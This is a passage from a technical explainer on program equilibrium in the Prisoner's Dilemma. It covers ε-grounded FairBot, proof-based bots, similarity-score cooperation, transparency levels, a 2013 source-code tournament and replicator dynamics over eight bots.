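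A program that bases its move on private random numbers could behave differently in simulations and in the real game. No algorithm can always determine whether a program's output depends on those numbers, so the simulation only records whether the program reads them, and the other players can punish a program that does. Filan doubted that players would easily agree on this rule, since they might see private randomness as their own business. Oesterheld thought this was reasonable and said some games might need to allow private randomness, for example for choosing a password.

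The programmers also have to agree on more than before. The programs still halt if they use different values of ε, but the theorem requires a common ε and the same public list. Filan saw this as a problem because there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them. Oesterheld described the need for this coordination as a drawback that the original ε-grounded FairBot doesn't have.

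### Without shared random numbers

If there is no public list, each program uses its own list and passes it to its simulations. The programs still halt, but each one now simulates a different repeated game. A third player may defect in one program's simulation, leading that program to punish the player, while everyone cooperates in another program's simulation.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces.

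- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

With a public list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because two lawyers are enough to punish a defector. Without a public list, suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. It bases this choice on a number further down its own list, which stays the same in all the simulations that use that list. Each of the other two programs therefore detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Both averages are more than 10,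 so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

No other program that works only by simulation can solve this problem, as long as it doesn't loop forever as a punishment. Cooper and colleagues define a program's depth as the length of its longest chain of simulations. This depth depends on the program's random numbers. A program can cheat by defecting only when its depth is at least t, and another program can detect this only when its own depth is greater than t.

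For the pirates, let t be the greatest depth that the first program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose the first pirate defects at depth t or more. To deter this, the second program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then the second pirate could defect at depth t + 1 or more. To deter that, the first program would have to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. Three copies of CliqueBot could enforce the same outcome, so programs that compare texts can reach equilibria that simulating programs can't.

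The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this difficulty. Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 have this form, as the formula for Y's payoff showed. In such games, there is an equilibrium for every outcome that the players can reach with independent random choices and that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. The three-player game in which player 1 redistributes units also has this form, and the new programs sustain cooperation there if ε is below 1/6.

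The equilibria include some that few people would choose. For example, one player could cooperate all the time and the other only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. Both get more than 1, so the theorem applies. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they show that cooperation is possible but also allow many bad outcomes. Players may also find it harder to settle on one equilibrium when there are more of them.

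In other two-player games, it can help for the programs to play different roles. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. With private random numbers, the new programs can't sustain the fair outcome, in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4. But player 2 could submit a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 could submit one that runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times.

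The second test run makes greed unprofitable. If player 2's program is greedy 25% of the time, it averages $3 when it receives the money. With one test, it receives the money 75% of the time and averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. With two tests, it receives the money 56% of the time and averages about $1.69. Unlike the cautious program above, player 1's program always halts here, because player 2's program never runs its opponent.

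Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can achieve without shared random numbers.

### Can it cooperate with programs that search for proofs?

One programmer might use simulation while another uses proofs. Oesterheld (2022) shows that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC and, under one condition, PrudentBot.

For FairBot, let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and let B be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot.

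1. PA ⊢ □B → A, from FairBot's code.
2. PA ⊢ A → B. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's move, so it always cooperates if FairBot does.
3. PA ⊢ □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem.
5. PA ⊢ A, from lines 1 and 4, since PA ⊢ □B by necessitation. ∎

PA can handle the randomness if ε is a number like 1/32. The program then takes a random string of bits as an extra input and cooperates immediately if the first five bits are all 0. Line 2 only requires checking two cases, strings that begin with five 0s and all other strings.

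Oesterheld explains the result by saying that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself. Since B is true exactly when A is, FairBot's rule becomes A ↔ □A, the same equation as when it plays its own copy. The same reasoning applies to other programs that check only whether the opponent is certain to cooperate. DoubleBot and the FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, although PrudentBot defects against both of them. WaitFairBot defects against its own copy, so it also defects against the ε-grounded FairBot.

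CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem in this match. It looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. That implication is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot. CIMCIC finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies its move.

PrudentBot's condition is that θ ≤ 1 − ε, where θ is the probability of defection that its loosened DefectBot test requires. The table shows the average payoffs for ε = 0.05.

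| Opponent | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| CIMCIC | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot with θ at most 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot with θ above 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| CliqueBot | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| DefectBot | 0.95 | 1.1 |

Oesterheld's proofs don't account for limits on proof length, but for DUPOC(k) this seems to be a small gap. Lines 1 to 3 also hold with □ₖ in place of □, and one short proof covers every k. Mutual cooperation for large k then follows from Critch's bounded theorem, if the proof system can describe programs that randomise. For CIMCIC(k), the limit only has to be large enough to allow the proof of line 2.

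A limited PrudentBot might even cooperate more easily with the ε-grounded FairBot than with DUPOC(k), because the ε-grounded FairBot doesn't search for proofs. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs DefectBot and copies its move, so PA has a short proof that it defects with probability 1 − ε. A PrudentBot(k) that counts this probability of defection as high enough should therefore cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot for large k, whatever the answer to the bounded consistency problem.

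Less is known about combining the two methods in games with more players. Oesterheld told Filan he was fairly sure that proof-based programs with shared random numbers could achieve every outcome in the folk theorem, probably by borrowing something from the ε-grounded design, but he knew of no paper that proves it.

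## How much difference between programs can be tolerated before cooperation stops paying?

Two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium even though each sometimes cooperates with a defector. An opponent doesn't gain by defecting, because the FairBots cooperate much more often with programs that cooperate. The payoffs determine how large this difference must be, and the same minimum applies to every program that sometimes misjudges its opponent.

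### The p − q condition

Suppose program X cooperates with probability p against an opponent that cooperates, and with probability q against one that defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an opponent that cooperates earns 2p on average. One that defects earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Cooperating therefore pays more if 2p > 1 + 2q, or

p − q > 1/2.

The opponent gives up one unit by cooperating and gains two units whenever X cooperates, so it benefits from cooperating only if doing so raises X's probability of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. If X's cooperation were worth G units instead of two, the threshold would be 1/G.

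For example, a test that misjudges 20% of cooperators and 20% of defectors has p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. Cooperators then earn 1.6 and defectors 1.4. If the test misjudges 30% of each, cooperators earn 1.4 and defectors 1.6, so defecting is better.

The opponent's author chooses which program to submit, so averages over many programs can be misleading. The relevant values are the highest p that any available cooperating program can get from X and the highest q that any available defecting program can get. If a test catches a thousand kinds of defector but misses one, then q = 1 against an author who finds the one it misses.

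| Program X | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CliqueBot and FairBot have the same values, but for different sets of opponents. CliqueBot's p is 1 only if the opponent's author can submit CliqueBot's exact text. For an author who doesn't know that text, p is 0, so defecting is better. FairBot's p is 1 for any author who can write a program that provably cooperates with it.

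An unexploitable program has q = 0, but this alone doesn't give anyone a reason to cooperate with it. If p is 0.4, a cooperator earns 0.8 against it and a defector earns 1. Making the program accept more opponents can raise p, but it can also raise q.

### Accepting nearly identical code

An obvious way to loosen CliqueBot is to ignore small differences. The program below, called NearBot here, accepts an opponent whose code differs from its own in at most one token (a single word, number or symbol of the programming language).

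```
if token_difference(opponent_source, my_source) <= 1: return C
else: return D
```

Changing one token, from "return C" to "return D", produces an exploiter.

```
if token_difference(opponent_source, my_source) <= 1: return D
else: return D
```

The exploiter is a copy of NearBot with one instruction changed so that it always defects. NearBot counts one difference and cooperates, so it gets 0 and the exploiter gets 3. If NearBot obtains its own text by quining, the exploiter's author changes the instruction but not the quoted copy of the code, so there is still only one difference.

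NearBot's p and q are both 1. An author who knows NearBot's code has no more reason to cooperate with it than with CooperateBot, even though the code looks almost the same as CliqueBot's.

A percentage limit has the same flaw. An exploiter that changes one token in a 1,000-token program is still 99.9% identical to the original. Requiring an exact match on "return C" doesn't help either, because the exploiter's author can change "<=" to ">" instead. That program cooperates with opponents whose code is very different and defects against NearBot. The number of differences is a poor guide to behaviour because a single token can reverse a program's move.

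### Differences that are safe to ignore

Some differences between programs never affect whether cooperation pays. Suppose a function N removes comments and extra spaces and standardizes variable names, without changing what a program does. NormBot cooperates if and only if N(opponent_source) = N(my_source).

NormBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with programs that have the same instructions as it does, apart from differences that don't affect their moves. Any such program makes the same move as NormBot against every opponent. NormBot cooperates with its own copy, so the program cooperates with NormBot. NearBot has no such guarantee, since it also accepts programs whose instructions differ in ways that can affect their moves.

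An author could add more rules to N, for example one that matches programs with the same conditions in a different order. Each correct rule lets NormBot cooperate with more programs while q stays at 0. But no list of rules can cover every case, because no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

To see why, suppose a program called Same could decide this for any two programs that always halt. For any computation M, we can write the following program.

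```
# Y_M, given the source code of Z
run M for as many steps as Z has characters
if M has finished: return D
else: return C
```

Y_M always halts. If M never finishes, Y_M cooperates with everyone, as CooperateBot does. If M finishes after, say, a million steps, Y_M defects against every opponent with at least a million characters of code. Same could therefore determine whether M ever finishes by comparing Y_M with CooperateBot. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M, so Same can't exist.

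This result doesn't prevent safe cooperation, because a program doesn't have to classify every opponent correctly. It can defect unless it establishes that cooperating is safe. NormBot and FairBot both do this, so they reject some harmless opponents but never accept an exploiter. FairBot also has an easier task, because it has to determine only one of its opponent's moves, not how the opponent behaves in every game.

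### Cooperating on the basis of a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study games in which each program receives only a number that indicates how different the two programs are, rather than its opponent's code. A mediator might supply the number, or the programs might learn that they come from the same code base.

In the simplest example, each program has a threshold θ and cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ. The actual difference between two programs is the distance between their thresholds, |θ₁ − θ₂|. Each program perceives this distance plus its own random error Z, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, for example, both programs perceive 1/4 + Z. The first cooperates if Z is at most 1/4, which happens 25% of the time, and the second cooperates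 if Z is at most 1/2, which happens 50% of the time.

Suppose Row and Column both choose a threshold of 1. The actual difference is 0, the error is never above 1, and both always cooperate. If Row lowers its threshold by δ, up to a maximum of 1/2, two things happen:

- Column perceives δ + Z and still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates with probability 1 − δ.
- Row also perceives δ + Z, but its threshold is now 1 − δ, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ.

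Row's cooperation falls twice as fast as Column's. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Row saves 2δ by cooperating less and loses 2δ because Column also cooperates less, so Row's average payoff doesn't change. The table shows several choices for Row when Column's threshold is 1. Its last column uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which make Column's cooperation worth three units to Row.

| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Row's payoff with 4, 3, 1, 0 |
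|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Row never cooperates, and Column cooperates half the time. So p is 1 and q is 1/2, which is exactly at the limit. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a weak one, because Row can switch to a threshold of 0.5 without lowering its own payoff and reduce Column's from 2 to 0.5. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Row would lose half a unit by switching.

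The same reasoning gives a condition for other kinds of error. Suppose both players use the threshold θ and one of them lowers it by Δ. That player's own probability of cooperating falls by P(θ − 2Δ < Z ≤ θ), while the opponent's falls by P(θ − Δ < Z ≤ θ). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that raising a threshold above the opponent's never helps, so with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 the pair is an equilibrium if and only if, for every Δ > 0,

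P(θ − 2Δ < Z ≤ θ) ≤ 2 · P(θ − Δ < Z ≤ θ).

When all errors between 0 and some maximum are equally likely, every shared threshold up to that maximum meets the condition. In the example above, a shared threshold of 0.3 is therefore also an equilibrium, in which each player cooperates 30% of the time, and mutual defection is another.

Larger errors don't by themselves make cooperation harder in this model. If all errors double in size, the players can double their thresholds and get the same outcomes. The shape of the error distribution matters more. If it has a single peak and every value in its range is possible, a shared threshold is an equilibrium only if it is no higher than the peak. If errors are normally distributed, half lie below the peak, so each player cooperates at most half the time and earns at most 1.5. If errors can be arbitrarily large, no threshold guarantees cooperation between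 copies. A program can guarantee it only by ignoring the score and always cooperating, which makes the program exploitable.

Faked scores are more damaging than large errors. In another version of the game, the opponent sometimes manipulates the score so that a program perceives a difference of 0, whatever the opponent is like. If manipulation succeeds with probability m, a program that always defects gets cooperation at least that often. So q is at least m, and full cooperation can't be an equilibrium if m is above 1/2.

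### Which outcomes a similarity score allows

A score can support as many outcomes as full access to the code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove another folk theorem: any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the opponent could hold that player to is an equilibrium for some measure of difference. The measure needs only two values, 0 for one particular pair of programs and 1 for every other pair, and each program punishes its opponent when it receives a 1. This is close to CliqueBot, except that whoever supplies the score compares the programs.

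Such a measure can support very unequal outcomes. For example, one player could always cooperate and average 4/3, while the other cooperates two thirds of the time and averages 7/3. The programs that produce this outcome count as similar even though they behave differently, and two copies of the same program can count as different.

More natural measures of similarity exclude these outcomes. The paper's uniqueness theorem applies to symmetric games in which each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. It assumes that the measure treats both players alike and that no program looks more similar to a given program than a copy of that program does. It also assumes that a player can make any move while looking as different from the opponent as possible. Under these conditions, both players earn the same in any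 equilibrium where no other outcome of the game would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The main idea of the proof is that a player who earned less could often gain by submitting a copy of the opponent's program. Similarity scores can therefore make it easier to settle on an equilibrium, which was difficult under the earlier folk theorems.

### Can programs learn to use the score?

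Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find such equilibria through training. To make the task harder than choosing between two moves, they had each network output a mathematical function. The closer this function is to one target function, the more the network cooperates, and the closer it is to another, the more it defects. Mutual cooperation gives each network −1 and mutual defection gives −5. Each network also receives a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differ.

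The networks took turns improving their own payoffs against the opponent's current version. In 26 runs from random starting networks, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, which a random network is very unlikely to do.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against its own copy and against random networks. All the networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. The two networks in each run then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, 56% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average,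 in line with the uniqueness theorem.

These networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but lost part of that cooperation while training against each other. The researchers suspect that learning to tell copies from random networks doesn't always teach a network to recognise a trained opponent that defects. The network may then cooperate with opponents that are too different from it, which would make q too high to deter defection.

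Learning is also difficult when programs have full access to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which Adrian Hutter used programs similar to the ε-grounded FairBot. Players who simply improved their own payoffs again failed to reach cooperation, but they succeeded when they used methods that account for how the opponent will learn in response.

### When a program can change without anyone noticing

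Duclaux and colleagues use a different model of partial information, in which a program receives a belief about its opponent. The belief is a list of possible programs with a probability for each, and it depends on the program the opponent submitted. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the submitted program. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

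A player has *undetectable deviations* if the player can always change a program's move without changing the opponent's belief. More exactly, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every possible move, there must be another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief.

*Theorem.* If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the ordinary game.

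In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Row cooperates. Row could replace its program with one that looks the same to Column but defects. Column's program would receive the same belief and make the same move, so Row would gain one unit. The same argument applies to Column. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because a program that always defects does so whatever its belief.

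NearBot has a similar problem. It checks whether an opponent's code is nearly identical to its own, and its exploiter passes this check just as a copy would. Tests of behavior can fail in the same way, because if an opponent is tested only on a fixed set of games, its author can change how it plays in all other games without being noticed.

### What happens to unexploitable programs

DUPOC(k) also loses its guarantee in this setting. The version that Duclaux and colleagues adapt to beliefs has an additional number α, which they call caution. It works as follows:

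1. For each program in its belief, it searches for a proof of up to k characters that the program would cooperate with it.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof.
3. It cooperates if the total is at least α.

Suppose α is 0.7 and the belief assigns 80% probability to a program that passes the test and 20% to DefectBot. Then the adapted DUPOC cooperates. If the opponent is in fact DefectBot, the adapted DUPOC gets 0, even though every proof it found was correct.

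More caution doesn't fully solve the problem, because a program with badly misleading beliefs might assign no probability to its actual opponent. Each proof also concerns what a program does when it knows exactly who it is playing, but the actual opponent may be less certain and make a different move.

### How much transparency is enough?

To measure how much information cooperation requires, Duclaux and colleagues adapted a library of eight programs in the same way. The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that run their opponent against simple programs before choosing a move. One of these copies the move its opponent makes against CooperateBot.

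The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways. The *behavioural* distance between two programs is the number of opponents in the library against which they make different moves. The *syntactic* distance is the number of changes needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

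They define the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that such a signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so a level of 0.5 means the signal supplies 1.5 bits. The table shows the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
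|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 0.5, less than half a bit of information is enough with either kind of signal. At a caution of 1, full cooperation requires full transparency, because with anything less, every belief gives some weight to DefectBot and an adapted DUPOC never cooperates.

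Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as the level rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a level of 0.47 is mutual defection, but full cooperation is possible at 0.48. Above each level in the table, both full cooperation and mutual defection are possible. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the level in the table, and none did below it.

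The failures below these levels occur because the programs respond only to whether the total probability reaches α, so a change that leaves the total on the same side of α doesn't affect the opponent's move. The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain these failures, since any transparency above zero gives each of the eight programs a slightly different belief, which makes changes detectable in principle.

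These levels depend heavily on the experiment. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, for which p − q only has to exceed 1/3, so payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 might require more transparency. The researchers also assumed that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit k. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution it also occurs at some low levels of transparency and not at the levels in between. The researchers didn't prove that more transparency always allows more cooperation.

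The choice of programs probably matters most for the syntactic signals. Changing "return C" to "return D" in DUPOC's code would produce a program that always defects, yet its code would differ from DUPOC's in only one place. The library's only constant defector is DefectBot, whose much shorter code is easy to tell apart from DUPOC's. If the library included near-copies, syntactic signals would have to be far more precise to separate cooperators from defectors.

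### Programs described by continuous parameters

Small differences are less dangerous if a small change in a program can cause only a small change in its behaviour. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a model with this property. Each player chooses a number θ between −5 and 5, and player 1 cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

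Player 2's probability is σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The function σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when x is 0. The number γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the opponent's parameter. If γ is 0, neither player responds to the other.

Suppose both parameters start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount h, its own probability of cooperating rises by about h/4 and player 2's rises by about γh/4. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, player 1 loses about h/4 from its own extra cooperation and gains about 2γh/4 from player 2's. The change therefore raises player 1's expected payoff if γ is above 1/2. This is the same limit as for p − q, but for a small change instead of a switch from defection to cooperation.

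For general payoffs, the critical value is

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

provided the denominator is positive. Todorov and colleagues simulated players who repeatedly adjust their parameters in whichever direction raises their own payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which γ* is 3/7, players who started near 0 moved towards defection when γ was below about this value and towards cooperation when it was above.

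Learning can lead to cooperation even where cooperation isn't an equilibrium. With the same payoffs and γ = 0.7, two players with θ = 5 almost always cooperate, but either can gain about one unit by choosing a much lower θ. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who switches from 5 to −5 reduces its own cooperation from nearly 100% to 18%, while the opponent's falls only to 82%. The player's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.45. The opponent responds too weakly because σ is almost flat near 1.

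At γ = 1.5, Todorov and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both players choose 5. At this value, each player's behaviour depends more on the opponent's parameter than on its own. A player who chooses −5 against an opponent at 5 cooperates 92% of the time, while the opponent cooperates only 8%. Players in this game cannot submit DefectBot, or show a parameter of 5 and defect anyway, so the equilibrium holds only within a narrow class of programs.

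The researchers also replaced the formula with a small neural network. The condition near the midpoint stays the same, except that γ becomes the ratio of the network's sensitivity to the opponent's parameter to its sensitivity to the player's own. When training could also change these sensitivities, networks that started with a ratio of 1.5 reached high payoffs. Networks that started with no sensitivity to either parameter didn't reliably reach cooperation, even though they could represent it. As in the experiments with similarity scores, training usually led to cooperation only when the programs responded to each other at the start.

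## Which programs do well when many compete?

A program's total score in a contest depends on which opponents it meets and how often, so an unexploitable program can finish behind an exploitable one. The evidence comes from tournaments, simulated populations and, more recently, programs written by language models.

### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen organised a Prisoner's Dilemma contest on LessWrong. Each entrant could submit one program, a Scheme function that received the opponent's source code and returned C (cooperate) or D (defect). Scheme can run text as code, so entries could simulate their opponents. The sample entry, for example, copied the move its opponent made against CooperateBot. The rules in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* prohibited file access.

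Before the deadline, one reader suggested adding a version of CliqueBot's test to every program. Each program would cooperate if the opponent's first 117 characters matched its own, and otherwise follow its author's usual strategy. This is less safe than comparing full texts. A Scheme function returns the value of its last expression, so an exploiter could copy the 117 characters and add a final expression that returns D. Someone else proposed looking for a particular ten-digit number in the opponent's code, but any defector could include that number too.

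Mennen's tournament had 21 entries. According to his *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. Some entries were fairly intricate, but these three ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random, and Sy's program was biased towards defecting.

Luck affected the results. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, no entry averaged more than 37.1 points, so the winner's 39 was above its own average. The lowest average was 24.2.

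Random programs may do well because they sometimes pass tests that constant programs always fail. For example, let TestBot be a version of PrudentBot that uses simulation instead of proof. TestBot runs a program once against TestBot and once against DefectBot, and cooperates only if the program cooperates with TestBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot and DefectBot can't pass this test, but a program that cooperates 25% of the time passes with probability 1/4 × 3/4, or about 19%. The table shows average scores with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

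| Opponent | DefectBot earns | A program that cooperates 25% of the time earns | CooperateBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |
| The sample entry | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| TestBot | 1 | 1.125 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Playing each of the first three opponents once, the random program totals 5.125 points, slightly more than DefectBot's 5. It would do badly among FairBots, which would defect because they can't prove that it cooperates. Against ten FairBots, it would average 7.5 points in total, while each FairBot would average 19.5.

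The 2013 result is therefore weak evidence against unexploitable programs, but it does show that reading an opponent's code is of little use if few opponents reward it. Mennen later suggested looking for rules that would make it easier to write effective programs, even if those rules disqualified many existing entries. A 2014 tournament let programs simulate each other before each move of a repeated game. It attracted eleven entries, and at least one, AnderBot, used no simulation.

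### How much one field can show

The best-known tournaments are two that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the 1980s for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs saw only past moves, and Tit for Tat won both tournaments. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a project that restored the surviving code from the second tournament so that the entries could run again.

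The project then entered them in a much larger tournament with more than 250 strategies. *A new preprint* (2025) reports that tit for tat didn't win and that the best entry from Axelrod's second contest came 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen had learned their strategies through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it receives. Even a tournament this large only approximates the range of possible strategies.

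A larger field makes a ranking less dependent on a few entrants, but someone still has to choose the field. Another approach is to look for stable mixtures of programs, meaning mixtures where no available program could do better by entering. The result still depends on which programs are available, but not on how many copies of each enter.

### Eight programs with full access to each other

Duclaux and colleagues did this for the eight programs from their transparency experiments, but here each program knows exactly which opponent it faces. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, there are four that simulate their opponent:

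- *TitForTatBot* copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot, like the sample entry from 2013.
- *DBot* does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- *OBot* cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- *EBot* defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with an auxiliary program that copies its opponent's move.

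The payoffs are again 3, 2, 0 and −1. The table gives the row program's payoff in each match when the limit on proof length is large. It assumes that proofs of failed searches don't fit within that limit, which affects only DUPOC's matches against DBot and EBot.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
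| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 7 |

DUPOC has the highest total if each of the eight programs plays every program once, including a copy of itself. But if ten more CooperateBots entered, EBot would lead with 37 points, followed by DefectBot with 36 and DUPOC with 35.

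### The stable mixtures

In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a program at random with fixed probabilities, and neither player could do better by changing their own. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the full set. All other equilibria are mixtures of these. The equilibria fall into three groups, and the table lists the strategies that either player can use in each.

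| Outcome | Strategies | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC alone | 2 |
| | 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 DUPOC | 2 |
| | 2/3 TitForTatBot, 1/3 DUPOC | 2 |
| | 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot, 1/9 DUPOC | 2 |
| Cooperation in 11/18 of games | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot alone | 0 |
| | 2/3 DefectBot, 1/3 OBot | 0 |

In the full-cooperation group, each player can use any of the four strategies whatever the other uses, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 extreme equilibria. Full defection gives four more, and partial cooperation gives one.

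In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players use DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. To see why, suppose a player uses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DUPOC with probability d. According to the payoff table, these three programs always cooperate with each other and earn 2. The mixture is therefore stable only if no other program can earn more than 2 against it.

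1. DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two programs, so 3c ≤ 2. CooperateBot's probability can't be above 2/3.
2. OBot earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC, so 2c + 3t ≤ 2.
3. Since c + t + d = 1, the condition on OBot means that d is at least (1 − c)/3. With c at most 2/3, d is at least 1/9.

The remaining programs add no restrictions. DUPOC is needed because it defects against both DefectBot and OBot, while CooperateBot and TitForTatBot each cooperate with a program that exploits them.

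### Why CooperateBot survives

A stable equilibrium may be hard to reach. To study which equilibria populations reach, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which programs meet at random and each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

Suppose all eight programs start with equal shares. DUPOC averages 15/8, or about 1.88, while the population averages 1.03, so DUPOC spreads. TitForTatBot and OBot also spread at first. CooperateBot averages only 0.88, so its share initially falls. As DUPOC becomes more common, OBot and the programs that exploit CooperateBot earn less and decline. Once they have nearly disappeared, CooperateBot earns 2 against almost every opponent, as much as DUPOC and TitForTatBot do. From then on, no remaining program has an advantage, and the shares stay almost constant.

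Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. Both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived with it in 955 runs, only TitForTatBot in 30, and only CooperateBot in 7. In the other 8 runs, only DUPOC survived.

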